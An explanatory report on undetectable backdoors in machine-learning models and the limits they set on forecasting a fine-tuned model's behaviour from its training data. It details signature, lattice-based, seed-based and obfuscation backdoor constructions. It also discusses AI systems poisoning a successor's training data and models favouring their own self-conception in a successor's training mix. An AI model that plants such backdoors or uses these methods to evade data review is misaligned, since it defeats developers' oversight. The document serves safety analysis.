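# Undetectable backdoors and the limits of forecasting a model's behavior from its training data

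## Forecasting a model's behavior from its training data

A machine-learning model's behavior comes from running a training algorithm on data, rather than from rules its developers write. Forecasting that behavior means predicting how the finished model will act before anyone has trained it, chiefly by reading the data. Cryptographers have separately studied backdoors, which are planted mechanisms that change a model's behavior on particular inputs and leave it otherwise normal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that some models can carry backdoors that no efficient test will find. Backdoors matter to forecasting when the people who prepared the data may want the forecast to be wrong.

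Suppose a company is about to fine-tune a new language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The company's current model wrote those examples. A reviewer receives the data set, which is far too large to read in full, and must approve the run or stop it.

This is close to current practice. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic relies heavily on two of its strongest models in-house for coding, agentic work and data generation. In an April 2026 risk assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists poisoning a successor's training data as one way the model could do harm. The company automatically filters much, but not all, of its training data, and staff spot-check it by hand. It concedes that these checks do not rule out the risk, and it relies more on having seen essentially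 no sign of a motive. Checking data by hand will not get easier either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review of code will become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what Claude writes, and training data are no quicker to read than code.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the reviewer's problem into a defined task. Given a target model, a fine-tuning data set and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning would meaningfully increase that failure mode. They consider this especially important where AI systems run their own fine-tuning experiments and no human is there to catch a bad model afterwards. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes another forecasting method, which condenses the training data into a pattern of the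 base model's internal activations, injects that pattern while the model answers test questions, before any fine-tuning, and checks how the answers change.

Chen and colleagues' best forecaster does clearly better than chance. But they built the test data themselves, and they didn't design it to defeat the forecaster, although they kept only failure-inducing examples that slipped past a safety monitor. The reviewer in the example above can't assume that the training data wasn't designed to defeat a forecaster.

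### The forecasting game

A training run can be written as M = T(D, r), where M is the trained model, D is the data set, T is the training algorithm, including the starting model and all settings, and r is a seed that collects every random choice in the run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The notation treats a randomized algorithm as a deterministic one that takes a string of coin tosses as a second input, a standard device that Goldreich (2001) explains in *Lecture Notes on Pseudorandomness*. D, T and r together determine M, so a forecaster that has all three lacks only the computation that produces M. With enough computing power, it could carry out the run in isolation and examine the result (a replay).

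The data designer (the person or AI system that writes or selects the data) and the forecaster then play the following game.

1. The developer fixes T, a definition of harmful behavior and a forecaster F, and the designer learns all three.
2. The designer hands over D.
3. The developer draws r at random.
4. F reads D, and in some versions also the training code and r, and either passes or rejects the run. Nobody has trained on D yet.
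5. If F passes the run, the developer carries it out and obtains M. The designer wins if M is harmful.

Other versions give the designer more control. In the MIT lecture *Backdoors in ML Models*, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) define an attacker by its capabilities and goal. The capabilities can include altering the data, the randomness, the training algorithm or the finished model. They note that an attacker who controls only the randomness may be able to make a model perform much worse by reordering the data.

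Experiments in which AI agents build models differ in how much the agents control. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), the agents search for and curate data while the starting model, the tools and the fine-tuning pipeline stay fixed, so they control only D. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten frontier models each had six days and 1,000 GPU-hours to turn a base model into an assistant. They selected the data and wrote the training procedures, so they controlled both D and T. They also chose which saved version to submit, which gave them some influence over luck.

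For the game, a model counts as harmful if it misbehaves markedly more often on ordinary inputs, or if the designer can efficiently produce inputs on which it misbehaves. The second condition is needed because tests on ordinary questions can miss a backdoor. Chen and colleagues, for example, ask each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, with exactly one misaligned answer per question, and sample 20 responses to each. They count a failure mode as having emerged when fine-tuning raises the rate of misaligned answers by a statistically significant amount that also exceeds the drift they see after fine-tuning on benign data. This is a sensible measure of how a model behaves on ordinary questions, but it would miss a model that answers all 200 properly and misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain string.

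Two numbers describe how good a forecaster is. Its *completeness* is the probability that it passes an honest, harmless run. Its *soundness error* is the highest probability with which a designer who knows the method gets a harmful run passed:

s = max over designers of Pr[F passes D and T(D, r) is harmful].

The maximum is over all designers with realistic (later, polynomial-time) computing power, and the probability is over the seed and any random choices made by the designer or F. The definition of completeness includes the word "harmless" because honest data can also produce a harmful model. For example, training on data with a narrow flaw sometimes makes a model broadly misaligned, and a forecaster should stop such a run.

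Completeness and soundness error mean little on their own. A forecaster that rejects everything has a perfect soundness error of zero, but its completeness is also zero, so no model ever gets trained. One that passes everything has perfect completeness and stops nobody. A forecaster that ignores the data and passes 70% of runs at random has a completeness of 0.7 and lets a capable designer through up to 70% of the time. Reading the data contributes the gap between the two numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the same two requirements for the related problem of checking that a hired company ran a training algorithm correctly. An honest company should be able to convince the verifier, and the verifier should reject any cheat with high probability.

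The soundness error must be lower if the designer may try more often. If the error is 1% per attempt, a designer who can submit a fresh data set after every rejection has up to a 63% chance of getting a harmful run accepted within a hundred attempts.

### Why the designer knows the method

The assumption that the designer has studied the forecaster is routine in cryptography. The University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) presents it as Kerckhoffs' postulate, under which the adversary sees every algorithm and only keys and random choices stay secret. A forecaster may therefore make secret random choices, such as which examples to read, but it cannot rely on the designer not knowing how it works.

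One backdoor defense that Goldwasser and colleagues analyze adds random noise to each input to wash out the small change that activates the backdoor. It works if the defender knows a bound on the size of that change. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for a larger change, and then the defense is no longer guaranteed to work.

Anthropic reports that most of its agents receive no information about the automated monitoring in place and are generally bad at guessing it. That may well lower the risk today, but it depends on the particular models and on how well the company keeps its secrets. Chen and colleagues have published their code and prompts, which any model with web access could read. They also suggest that forecasters could in future provide a reward signal for training a data generator to produce data predicted to be safe. This would remove the designer's ignorance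 of the forecaster altogether, because the generator would learn to produce whatever the forecaster passes. If the forecaster has a blind spot, training could steer the generator into it even if no human or machine intended that.

There is little evidence on whether an AI designer would *want* to mislead a forecaster. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to for them, such as their weights or their goals. They then asked each model to set the mix of a successor's training pool, which held six self-conceptions in equal shares. The models raised the share of their own self-conception to half the pool in 67% to 88% of responses, depending on the self-conception. These were multiple-choice answers to hypothetical scenarios, so they show stated preferences, and nothing in the setup called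 for concealment. Still, they make it harder to assume that an AI designer has no stake in its successor.

### Backdoors, triggers and keys

Goldwasser and colleagues explain backdoors with the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount as input, and outputs an approval or a refusal. The bank tests it on held-out records and finds it accurate. But the company has secretly built in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

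The mechanism inside the classifier is the *backdoor*. The altered application is a *trigger*, and the secret information the company uses to compute the alteration is the *backdoor key*. The bank's accuracy test doesn't detect the backdoor because a random sample of ordinary applications will practically never include a trigger. In the fine-tuning case, the successor model takes the place of the classifier, and a trigger could be a phrase in a prompt.

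### The cryptographic definitions

A precise claim that nobody can find a backdoor has to specify how much computation the searcher can use. Cryptographers call a computation efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps on inputs of length n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight but squares 2ⁿ, so a modest increase in input size can put an exponential search out of reach of any computer. Efficient algorithms may also make random choices.

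A probability is *negligible* if it eventually drops below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Goldreich points out that this definition fits the notion of efficiency because an event with negligible probability still has negligible probability if someone repeats the experiment polynomially many times.

A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given the output for a random input, every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because cryptographers believe that an ordinary computer cannot recover the primes from their product in polynomial time. Any one-way function can be used to build *digital signatures*. The signer generates a secret signing key, which can sign any message, and a public verification key, which anyone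 can use to check the signature. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can forge a signature on a new message, even when given valid signatures on many messages of its choice. A backdoor designer similarly wants triggers that the model can recognize but only the key holder can make.

The remaining definitions concern what it means for two things to look alike, and they apply to probability distributions rather than to single objects. The *advantage* of a test A in telling distribution X from distribution Y is the difference between the probabilities that it answers 1 on a sample from each:

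|Pr[A(X) = 1] − Pr[A(Y) = 1]|.

If the advantage is negligible for every polynomial-time test, X and Y are *computationally indistinguishable*. If it is negligible for every test, including those with unlimited computing power, they are *statistically close*. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Haitner, 2011) states that the best possible advantage equals the statistical distance between the distributions, which is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences in probability.

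A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time have a statistical distance of 0.01, so no method can tell them apart from a single toss with an advantage above one percentage point. Over 10,000 tosses, the biased coin averages 5,100 heads and the fair coin 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50, so a test that guesses "biased" above 5,050 heads has an advantage of roughly 68 points. A fixed bias of one point is therefore too large to count as statistically close in the cryptographer's sense. A bias of 2⁻ⁿ is small enough. Detecting it would take on the order of 2²ⁿ tosses, and a faster computer would not reduce that number, because fewer tosses don't contain enough evidence.

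A *pseudorandom generator* is an efficient, deterministic program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string. The Ottawa lecture gives a toy version that turns three random bits into four. Its outputs cover seven of the sixteen possible four-bit strings. A test that looks a string up in the list of outputs accepts everything the generator produces but only 7/16 of truly random strings, an advantage of 9/16. The two distributions are therefore far apart. But the test works by listing every output, and when the input has 1,024 bits the list has up to 2¹⁰²⁴ entries. For a real generator the statistical distance is still at least one half, and no efficient test can detect the difference.

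Everything computational in this picture rests on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but if it is false, pseudorandom generators cannot exist, according to the Ottawa lecture. Goldreich adds that without such generators, two efficiently sampled distributions that are noticeably far apart cannot be computationally indistinguishable. So a backdoor that is detectable in principle but not by any efficient test depends on the same assumption.

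For models, the two distributions are the output of honest training and the output of a procedure that plants a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if they are computationally indistinguishable, either to a *black-box* detector, which can only query the model, or to a *white-box* detector, which can also read its full description, including its weights. Some constructions meet the stronger, white-box standard. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors that leave the two distributions statistically close even when the detector has every weight.

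Even if nobody can find such a backdoor in the finished model, that does not by itself rule out a forecaster with high completeness and low soundness error. The forecaster reads D, which may carry traces that the weights do not. A designer who controls only D must also plant the backdoor through a training algorithm that someone else chose. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that at least one way of doing this, through the labels of poisoned examples, cannot give the designer any cryptographic protection.

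## How undetectable backdoors are built

Some provably undetectable backdoors require the attacker to alter the finished model, while others require altering only the random choices that went into it. Most use a definition from Goldwasser and colleagues.

### The definition

The definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train, which receives examples from some data distribution and returns a classifier h that labels every input +1 or −1. In the notation T(D, r), Train is T run on honest data with a truly random seed. A backdoor adds two efficient algorithms:

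- *Backdoor* runs in place of Train. It receives examples from the same distribution and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key.
- *Activate* takes an input x and the key, and returns a trigger x′ that lies close to x and gets the opposite label, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if the outputs of Backdoor and Train are computationally indistinguishable for every data distribution. The weaker version of this definition covers only black-box detectors, and the stronger version also covers white-box detectors.

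The definition doesn't separately require h̃ to be accurate, because undetectability already implies it. If Train usually produced classifiers with 95% accuracy and Backdoor produced classifiers with 90% accuracy, anyone could tell them apart by testing them on fresh examples. For the same reason, triggers must be vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs.

Suppose a training algorithm produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, meaning that no small change to an input ever flips its label. If that algorithm admits an undetectable backdoor, then there is also a classifier in which *every* input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test can distinguish it from the robust ones. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a significant obstacle to certifying that a given classifier is robust.

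A backdoor is undetectable only relative to Train, the honest training algorithm. A strange component in a network reveals an attack only if Train never produces one, so a proof of undetectability is only as interesting as the version of Train it assumes.

A backdoor can also be non-replicable, meaning that seeing pairs of inputs and their triggered versions does not help anyone without the key make a new trigger. The definition has to compare what an outsider can do with and without seeing those pairs, because a classifier may have adversarial examples that nobody planted, and an outsider might find those anyway.

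### Backdoors from digital signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce a construction that works for every model, starting with a simple checksum. They divide the entries of an input into n groups, fix a secret bit for each group, and add a component to the network that compares the parity of the signs in each group with that group's secret bit. If all the groups match, the component overrides the network's answer. With 128 groups, a given input matches with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so a billion test inputs have roughly a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of triggering the backdoor. But anyone who knows the secret bits can make any input match by changing at most 128 signs.

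The trouble is that the secret bits are written into the network, where anyone who reads it can find them. A large enough set of triggers reveals them as well. A digital signature avoids both problems, because checking a signature takes only the public verification key. The construction treats each input as three parts (w, y, σ), where w is the bulk of the input, y is a single bit for the answer the attacker wants, and σ is a stretch of n bits that could hold a signature. The backdoored model is

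h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The verification key is part of the model, and the signing key is the backdoor key. Making a trigger changes at most n + 1 positions of the input.

Black-box undetectability follows from the security of the signature scheme. The models h and h̃ give the same answer on every input that does not contain a valid signature, so a detector limited to queries can find a difference only by submitting an input with a valid signature. Without the signing key, it would have to forge one, and succeeding with more than negligible probability would break the scheme. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because triggers are signed messages and a secure scheme prevents forgery even by someone who has seen many of them.

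Like digital signatures, the construction requires only that one-way functions exist, which is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography. The attacker can start from any trained classifier, so they don't need the training data.

A white-box detector may well succeed, however, because the verification component runs unconcealed alongside the original network. Ordinary training would not be expected to produce a network that checks signatures, so a reviewer who recognizes such a component has good evidence of a backdoor. Even then, the reviewer could not find an input that triggers it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network of only four layers can check signatures from one lattice-based scheme, which makes the added component small and more natural-looking. They could not prove, however, that it looks like the result of training.

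### Hiding a backdoor in the seed

To get past a white-box detector, the attacker can use a part of the model that is random in honest models too. Goldwasser and colleagues do this for *random Fourier features*, a learning method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer, whose weights keep the random values they start with. Training adjusts only the output weights. The classifier is

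h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

where the sum runs over the m hidden units and sgn gives +1 or −1 according to the sign. Each gᵢ is a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution, where d is the length of the input, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The seed determines all the gᵢ and bᵢ, and the data influence only the output weights wᵢ.

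The backdoor works because the cosine function repeats. Adding a whole number to x leaves cos(2πx) unchanged, but adding a half-integer such as 0.5 or 3.5 flips its sign. For example, cos(2π · 0.1) ≈ 0.81, and adding 3.5 to 0.1 gives cos(2π · 3.6) ≈ −0.81.

The attacker picks a secret vector ω and, instead of drawing each gᵢ from the normal distribution, draws it so that ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ is extremely close to a half-integer. The vector ω is the backdoor key, and adding it to any input x triggers the backdoor. This shifts every ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by almost exactly a half-integer, which flips the sign of every cosine and therefore of the whole sum.

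For example, suppose a network has two hidden units whose brackets are 0.1 and 0.3 for some input, so the cosines are 0.81 and −0.31. If the output weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the sum is 0.24 and the label is +1. If the key shifts the first bracket by 3.5 and the second by 1.5, the cosines become −0.81 and 0.31, the sum becomes −0.24, and the label becomes −1. The two shifts need not be equal, and the output weights can be anything, so the construction works with any method of training the output layer, including methods designed to make it robust. The construction does assume that the trained sum is never too close to zero, because the shifts are only approximately half-integers and the small errors could otherwise change the sign.

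### Why nobody can see the pancakes

Honest vectors gᵢ form a round cloud in d dimensions. The attacker's vectors form the same cloud cut into thin parallel layers perpendicular to ω, with gaps between them. Cryptographers call this distribution *Gaussian pancakes*. Someone who knew ω could recognize it immediately by computing ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ for every hidden unit and seeing that all the results are half-integers. The two distributions are therefore far apart statistically, but it is hard to find the direction ω that reveals the difference.

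Standard statistics don't reveal the secret direction, because the layers are so close together. If inputs have a million entries and the key changes only 100 of them, the key has length 20 in the construction. The layers then lie 1/20 apart, while the cloud has a standard deviation of 1. The average and spread along the secret direction are almost exactly those of the round cloud, so spectral defenses, which search for directions with unusual spread, would not find it.

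The evidence that all other efficient methods also fail comes from problems about lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, made up of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors. A lattice is easy to describe with long vectors that hide how close together its points are, and when the dimension is large, no known efficient algorithm can find good approximations to its shortest vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two standard problems of this kind is hard even for quantum computers. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the same assumption.

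Three steps connect the backdoor to lattices:

1. Suppose an efficient detector can tell backdoored classifiers from honest ones. Someone who receives a set of vectors and wants to know whether they are pancakes can then use them as the hidden weights, train the output layer as usual, and hand the result to the detector. Normal vectors produce an honest classifier and pancakes produce a backdoored one, so the detector's answer settles the matter.
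2. Telling pancakes from a normal distribution would solve a problem known as *continuous learning with errors*. Here each sample consists of a random normal vector y and a number z between 0 and 1. Either z is pure chance, or it is the fractional part of γ⟨y, s⟩ plus a little noise, for a secret direction s and a fixed scale γ. The task is to decide which. Pancakes are what remains after keeping only the samples with z close to ½.
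3. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that an efficient solution to this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in *every* lattice.

The word "every" in the last step matters because many problems are hard only in their worst cases. Such problems are useless to an attacker who generates an instance at random, since a typical instance is easy. Here, a detector that worked on typical backdoored models would also solve the hardest lattice problems.

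The detector may have the vectors and the training data, because the person carrying out the first step has both. Goldwasser and colleagues state that the backdoor stays undetectable even after the attacker reveals all the randomness used in training. The attacker otherwise follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, so a client who demanded proof that the computation ran correctly could still receive a backdoored model, unless the client also checked where the random seed came from.

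The construction has limits. Anyone with an input and its triggered version can get the key by subtracting one from the other, and then use the backdoor themselves. Keeping the trigger small also shrinks the lattice problem behind the backdoor. In the example with a million entries, the hidden structure occupies only 100 dimensions, and the theorem guarantees security as the dimensions grow, not at any particular size. In practical networks, training usually adjusts the hidden weights, so they don't stay random. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive this training.

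*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* sketches a second seed-based backdoor, for networks whose hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The network averages the outputs of its randomly weighted units and compares the average with a threshold. The attacker draws the hidden weights from a distribution with slightly more spread along one secret direction that involves few coordinates. A trigger moves the input along that direction and raises the average above the threshold, so this backdoor can turn a negative answer into a positive one but not the reverse. Detecting the extra spread is the *sparse PCA* problem (PCA, or principal component analysis, is the usual way of finding directions with large spread). This problem is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. The planted clique problem is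 to determine whether someone has hidden a small group of mutually connected nodes in a large random graph.

### A backdoor that is nearly invisible to unlimited computing power

A detector with enough time could find the 2022 backdoors. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor for deep networks that would mostly escape even that detector. Unlike the 2022 backdoors, it lets the key holder take any input x and produce another input x′ that may look quite different but that the model maps to almost the same output. An attacker could use such a collision to make a recognition system miss something it should flag, or match two unrelated things.

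The result holds for networks that satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a random matrix A with m rows and independent normal entries, where m is smaller than n. Training never changes A.
- The remaining layers preserve distances up to bounded factors (they are *bi-Lipschitz*), so they neither push close points far apart nor squeeze distant points together.
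- Inputs consist of whole numbers from a bounded range, like the pixel values 0 to 255.

Random compression of this kind is a standard tool because it approximately preserves distances between data points. The condition on the later layers is more restrictive because it rules out any further compression, and an image classifier with ten possible answers normally compresses its input a great deal. For their demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues therefore trained a network to turn small pictures of clothing into lists of numbers, and put a separate linear classifier on top. The combination reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so networks under these constraints can learn something useful.

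The key is a random vector z whose n entries are all +1 or −1. The attacker draws the matrix A from the normal distribution, conditioned on Az being almost zero. By linearity, A(x + z) is then almost equal to Ax, and the later layers cannot magnify the difference by much. The rest of training, including the data, is unchanged.

This condition leaves very little visible mark on A, because honest matrices already have such vectors. For a fixed z, the chance that one row of a random matrix sends z to within κ√n of zero is about 0.8κ when κ is small, so the chance that all m rows do so is about (0.8κ)ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ candidates for z, so the expected number that work is 2ⁿ(0.8κ)ᵐ, which exceeds one as long as κ is somewhat larger than 2^(−n/m). With n = 1,000 and m = 50, a typical random matrix has a vector z for which κ is around one millionth. An honest model therefore contains collisions just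 as a backdoored one does, but nobody knows what they are, whereas the attacker knows one because they chose z and A together.

The attacker's procedure favors matrices for which more vectors work. If N(A) is the number of vectors that work for A, the procedure produces A with probability proportional to N(A) times A's probability under the honest procedure. The main technical step in the proof shows that N(A) varies little from one random matrix to the next. It follows that the total variation distance (also called statistical distance) between honest and backdoored models is of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor, and no detector's advantage can exceed this distance.

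This distance shrinks as n/m grows, but it is not negligible in the cryptographer's sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that an efficient test can achieve an advantage close to it. The test sums the squares of the entries of A. The total averages mn for an honest matrix and about mn − m for a backdoored one, with a standard deviation of √(2mn) or slightly less. This gives the test an advantage of about 6 percentage points for n = 1,000 and m = 50, and about 16 points for the clothing network, which has n = 784 and m = 256. The advantage would fall below one point only if the input were roughly 800 times as long as the first layer's output. Someone who could inspect on the order of n/m models from the same supplier, each with its own key, could also accumulate enough evidence to detect the backdoors. "Statistically undetectable" therefore means here that a single model provides only weak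 evidence of a backdoor.

### How much power the key provides

A backdoor is useful only if outsiders cannot do the same thing without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this by *backdoor strength*, which is the smallest gap between two outputs that any efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap the key holder must accept. A strength above one means the key gives its holder an advantage. For their construction, the strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by the distortion of the later layers. With n = 1,000 and m = 50, 2^(n/m) is about a million and √(nm) is about 224, so the strength is in the thousands if the later layers distort little. The limit on outsiders assumes that lattice problems are hard to solve, and an outsider with unlimited computing power could find z by trying every possibility.

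In small experiments, the gap was much larger than the theorem requires. Matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows sent the planted vector to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of zero, while the best vectors that three other algorithms found ended up between 0.03 and 0.13 from zero. But these matrices lie outside the range the theorem covers. A matrix of that size generated without a backdoor would almost never have a vector as good as the planted one, so a detector with unlimited computing power could recognize the backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient detectors still could not, but they leave the question open.

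By the same measure, the lattice backdoor of 2022 is weak. Bogdanov and colleagues report, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that its strength is less than one, meaning that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their triggers need far smaller changes than naturally arising adversarial examples, but they had not analyzed what an efficient outsider could achieve. The finding does not affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable. It does mean that the key gives its owner little advantage over others, and that the danger in such a model comes as much from its architecture as from the attacker.

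### What obfuscation adds

The signature backdoor is powerful, but it is visible in the weights. The lattice backdoor is not visible there, but it is weak and easy to copy. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) combines the advantages of both in a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. It works with any method of training the original network, but it requires the honest developer to obfuscate the model after training.

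The construction uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites a circuit without changing its function. If two circuits have the same size and agree on every input, their rewritten versions are computationally indistinguishable. The honest developer trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network. The attacker does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

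Obfuscating the signature backdoor would not be enough by itself, because obfuscation's guarantee covers only circuits that agree on every input, and the backdoored circuit disagrees with the original on inputs that carry a valid signature. Kalavasis and colleagues address this with a pseudorandom generator that stretches λ random bits into 2λ. The attacker picks a secret string s and stores in the circuit only the generator's output on s. The backdoor activates when the generator maps one part of the input to the stored value and another part contains a valid signature.

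The proof that the backdoor is undetectable starts by replacing the stored value with a truly random string of 2λ bits. No efficient algorithm can detect this change, because doing so would break the generator. The generator has at most 2^λ outputs among 2^(2λ) possible strings, so for λ = 128 the random string is one of them with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. In all other cases, no input can open the backdoor, so the circuit agrees with the honest one everywhere and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Since the original backdoored model is indistinguishable from the one with the random string, it is also indistinguishable from the honest model.

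A backdoor guarded by a logical puzzle can be detectable even if the puzzle comes from a class that is hard to solve in general. Kalavasis and colleagues explain that for any particular solvable puzzle, there is a trivial detector with the solution written into it. To be undetectable, the backdoor needs a puzzle drawn at random from a distribution that defeats every efficient detector, which a pseudorandom generator provides.

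In an image or a table of numbers, an attacker can put the trigger in the least significant bits of the input, so the change can be as small as they like. Text has no such bits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume that an attacker can hide a string of bits in an ordinary-looking prompt. Under this assumption, they show that a model can behave normally until it receives the right hidden string, then imitate a second, malicious model. They don't construct the hiding method in detail, and they leave non-replicability for language models to later work.

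The main objection, raised by Bogdanov and colleagues, is that even the honestly generated models must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them contrived. They add that indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues had already argued that companies have good reasons to obfuscate, since a readable model can reveal trade secrets or private training data. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that anyone trains models this way. If honest developers release ordinary weights, an obfuscated network stands out whether or not it contains a backdoor, and the theorem does not apply. A buyer could also refuse obfuscated models. The result does show that a buyer who accepts them has no general way to check for backdoors.

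### What each construction alters

Two papers from May 2026 extend this line of work to modern image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that, under the sparse PCA assumption, backdoors in the weights of pre-trained classifiers can be indistinguishable from harmless random noise in the weights. According to a summary by Bogdanov and colleagues, Eggen, Reiestad and co-authors place a backdoor in a classifier's internal representations and report that it withstood several defenses in experiments.

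The table compares the constructions by what the attacker has to alter. None of them alters the training data, so someone who read every training example would find exactly the data that an honest run uses. In the signature, obfuscation and pre-trained-classifier results, the attacker changes the model itself after training. In the white-box results for random features, from 2022 and 2026, the attacker changes only the seed.

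| Construction | What the attacker alters | What the detector sees | Assumption behind undetectability | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Finished model | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist | Any classifier |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | Seed | Full model, training data and seed | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | One hidden layer of cosine units with random, untrained weights |
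| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | Seed | Full model, training data and seed | Planted clique, through sparse PCA | One hidden layer of ReLU units with random, untrained weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Seed | Full model | None (lattice problems limit what outsiders can do without the key) | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer, distance-preserving later layers and whole-number inputs |
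| Kalavasis and colleagues | Trained model, before obfuscation | Full obfuscated model | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | Any network that an honest developer would also obfuscate |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Finished model | Full model | Sparse PCA is hard | Pre-trained image classifiers, compared with a noisy copy |

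## What the backdoor theorems imply for a forecaster

A short calculation shows that undetectability limits what forecasters can predict, whether they read only the data or also examine the code and the seed. This result applies to any undetectable backdoor, whatever its mechanism.

### Completeness and soundness error

Let V₀ be everything the forecaster F sees before an honest run, and V₁ everything it sees before a backdoored run. Depending on the version of the game, this may be the data alone or the data, the training code and the seed. F answers "pass" or "reject", so F is itself a test for telling V₀ from V₁, with advantage

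|Pr[F passes V₀] − Pr[F passes V₁]|.

If F is efficient and the two views are computationally indistinguishable, this advantage is at most some negligible amount ε. Suppose the honest run yields a harmless model, which F passes with probability c, its completeness. F then passes the backdoored run with probability at least c − ε. The backdoored model is harmful because the designer can use the key to make it misbehave. The soundness error s is at least the success rate of this one designer, so

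s ≥ c − ε.

A forecaster that ignores its input and passes runs at random achieves s = c, and no efficient forecaster does noticeably better against this designer. This holds whether F is a statistical test, a language model that reads every example, or a combination of the two. F could even replay the run, since training takes polynomial time. The inequality requires only that F is efficient and doesn't have the backdoor key.

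Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 runs, 100 of which carry such a backdoor, and the forecaster passes 95% of clean runs. It passes 855 of the 900 clean runs and about 95 of the 100 backdoored ones. Backdoored runs therefore make up about 10% of the 950 runs that pass and 10% of the 50 that fail, the same as their share of all runs. A developer who initially saw a 10% chance that a run was backdoored should keep that estimate after either verdict. If the soundness error were 5%, only five backdoored runs would pass, and a pass would lower the estimate to about 0.6%.

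Making the forecaster stricter doesn't help, because it rejects honest runs at the same rate as backdoored ones. A developer who uses it to stop half of the backdoored runs will also lose half of the honest ones.

For Bogdanov and colleagues' 2026 backdoor, ε is small but not negligible. Suppose a forecaster uses their sum-of-squares test and sets it to pass 95% of honest runs. With 1,000 inputs and 50 first-layer outputs, the test will also pass about 93% of backdoored runs. A pass would then lower the forecaster's probability of a backdoor from 10% to only 9.8%, and no forecaster could do much better.

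The inequality also assumes that the honest run is harmless, which is doubtful for random Fourier features. As noted earlier, outsiders can attack those backdoored models more effectively than the key holder can. Anyone can check efficiently whether such an attack succeeds, so by indistinguishability it must succeed about as often on honest models. Honest models would then count as harmful too, and a good forecaster should reject them all. The theorem still shows that nobody can efficiently tell the two kinds of model apart, but it implies less about harm than it first seems to. The construction of Bogdanov and colleagues avoids this problem because outsiders cannot efficiently find collisions of comparable quality in either kind of model.

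### A forecaster that sees only the data

In the original forecasting game, the developer draws the seed after the designer hands over the data. But the white-box theorems for random features and frozen first layers require a designer who can tamper with the seed. Such a designer could be an outside company that does the training, or an AI agent that runs its own experiments.

A forecaster that reads only the data fails against such a designer, even if the designer uses no cryptography. The honest and backdoored runs use the same data set D, so V₀ and V₁ are identical and ε is zero. Both runs therefore have the same chance of passing, and s ≥ c holds even if the forecaster has unlimited computing power. The designer doesn't need to hide anything in the seed either. A seed that produced obviously odd weights would work, because this forecaster never reads the seed.

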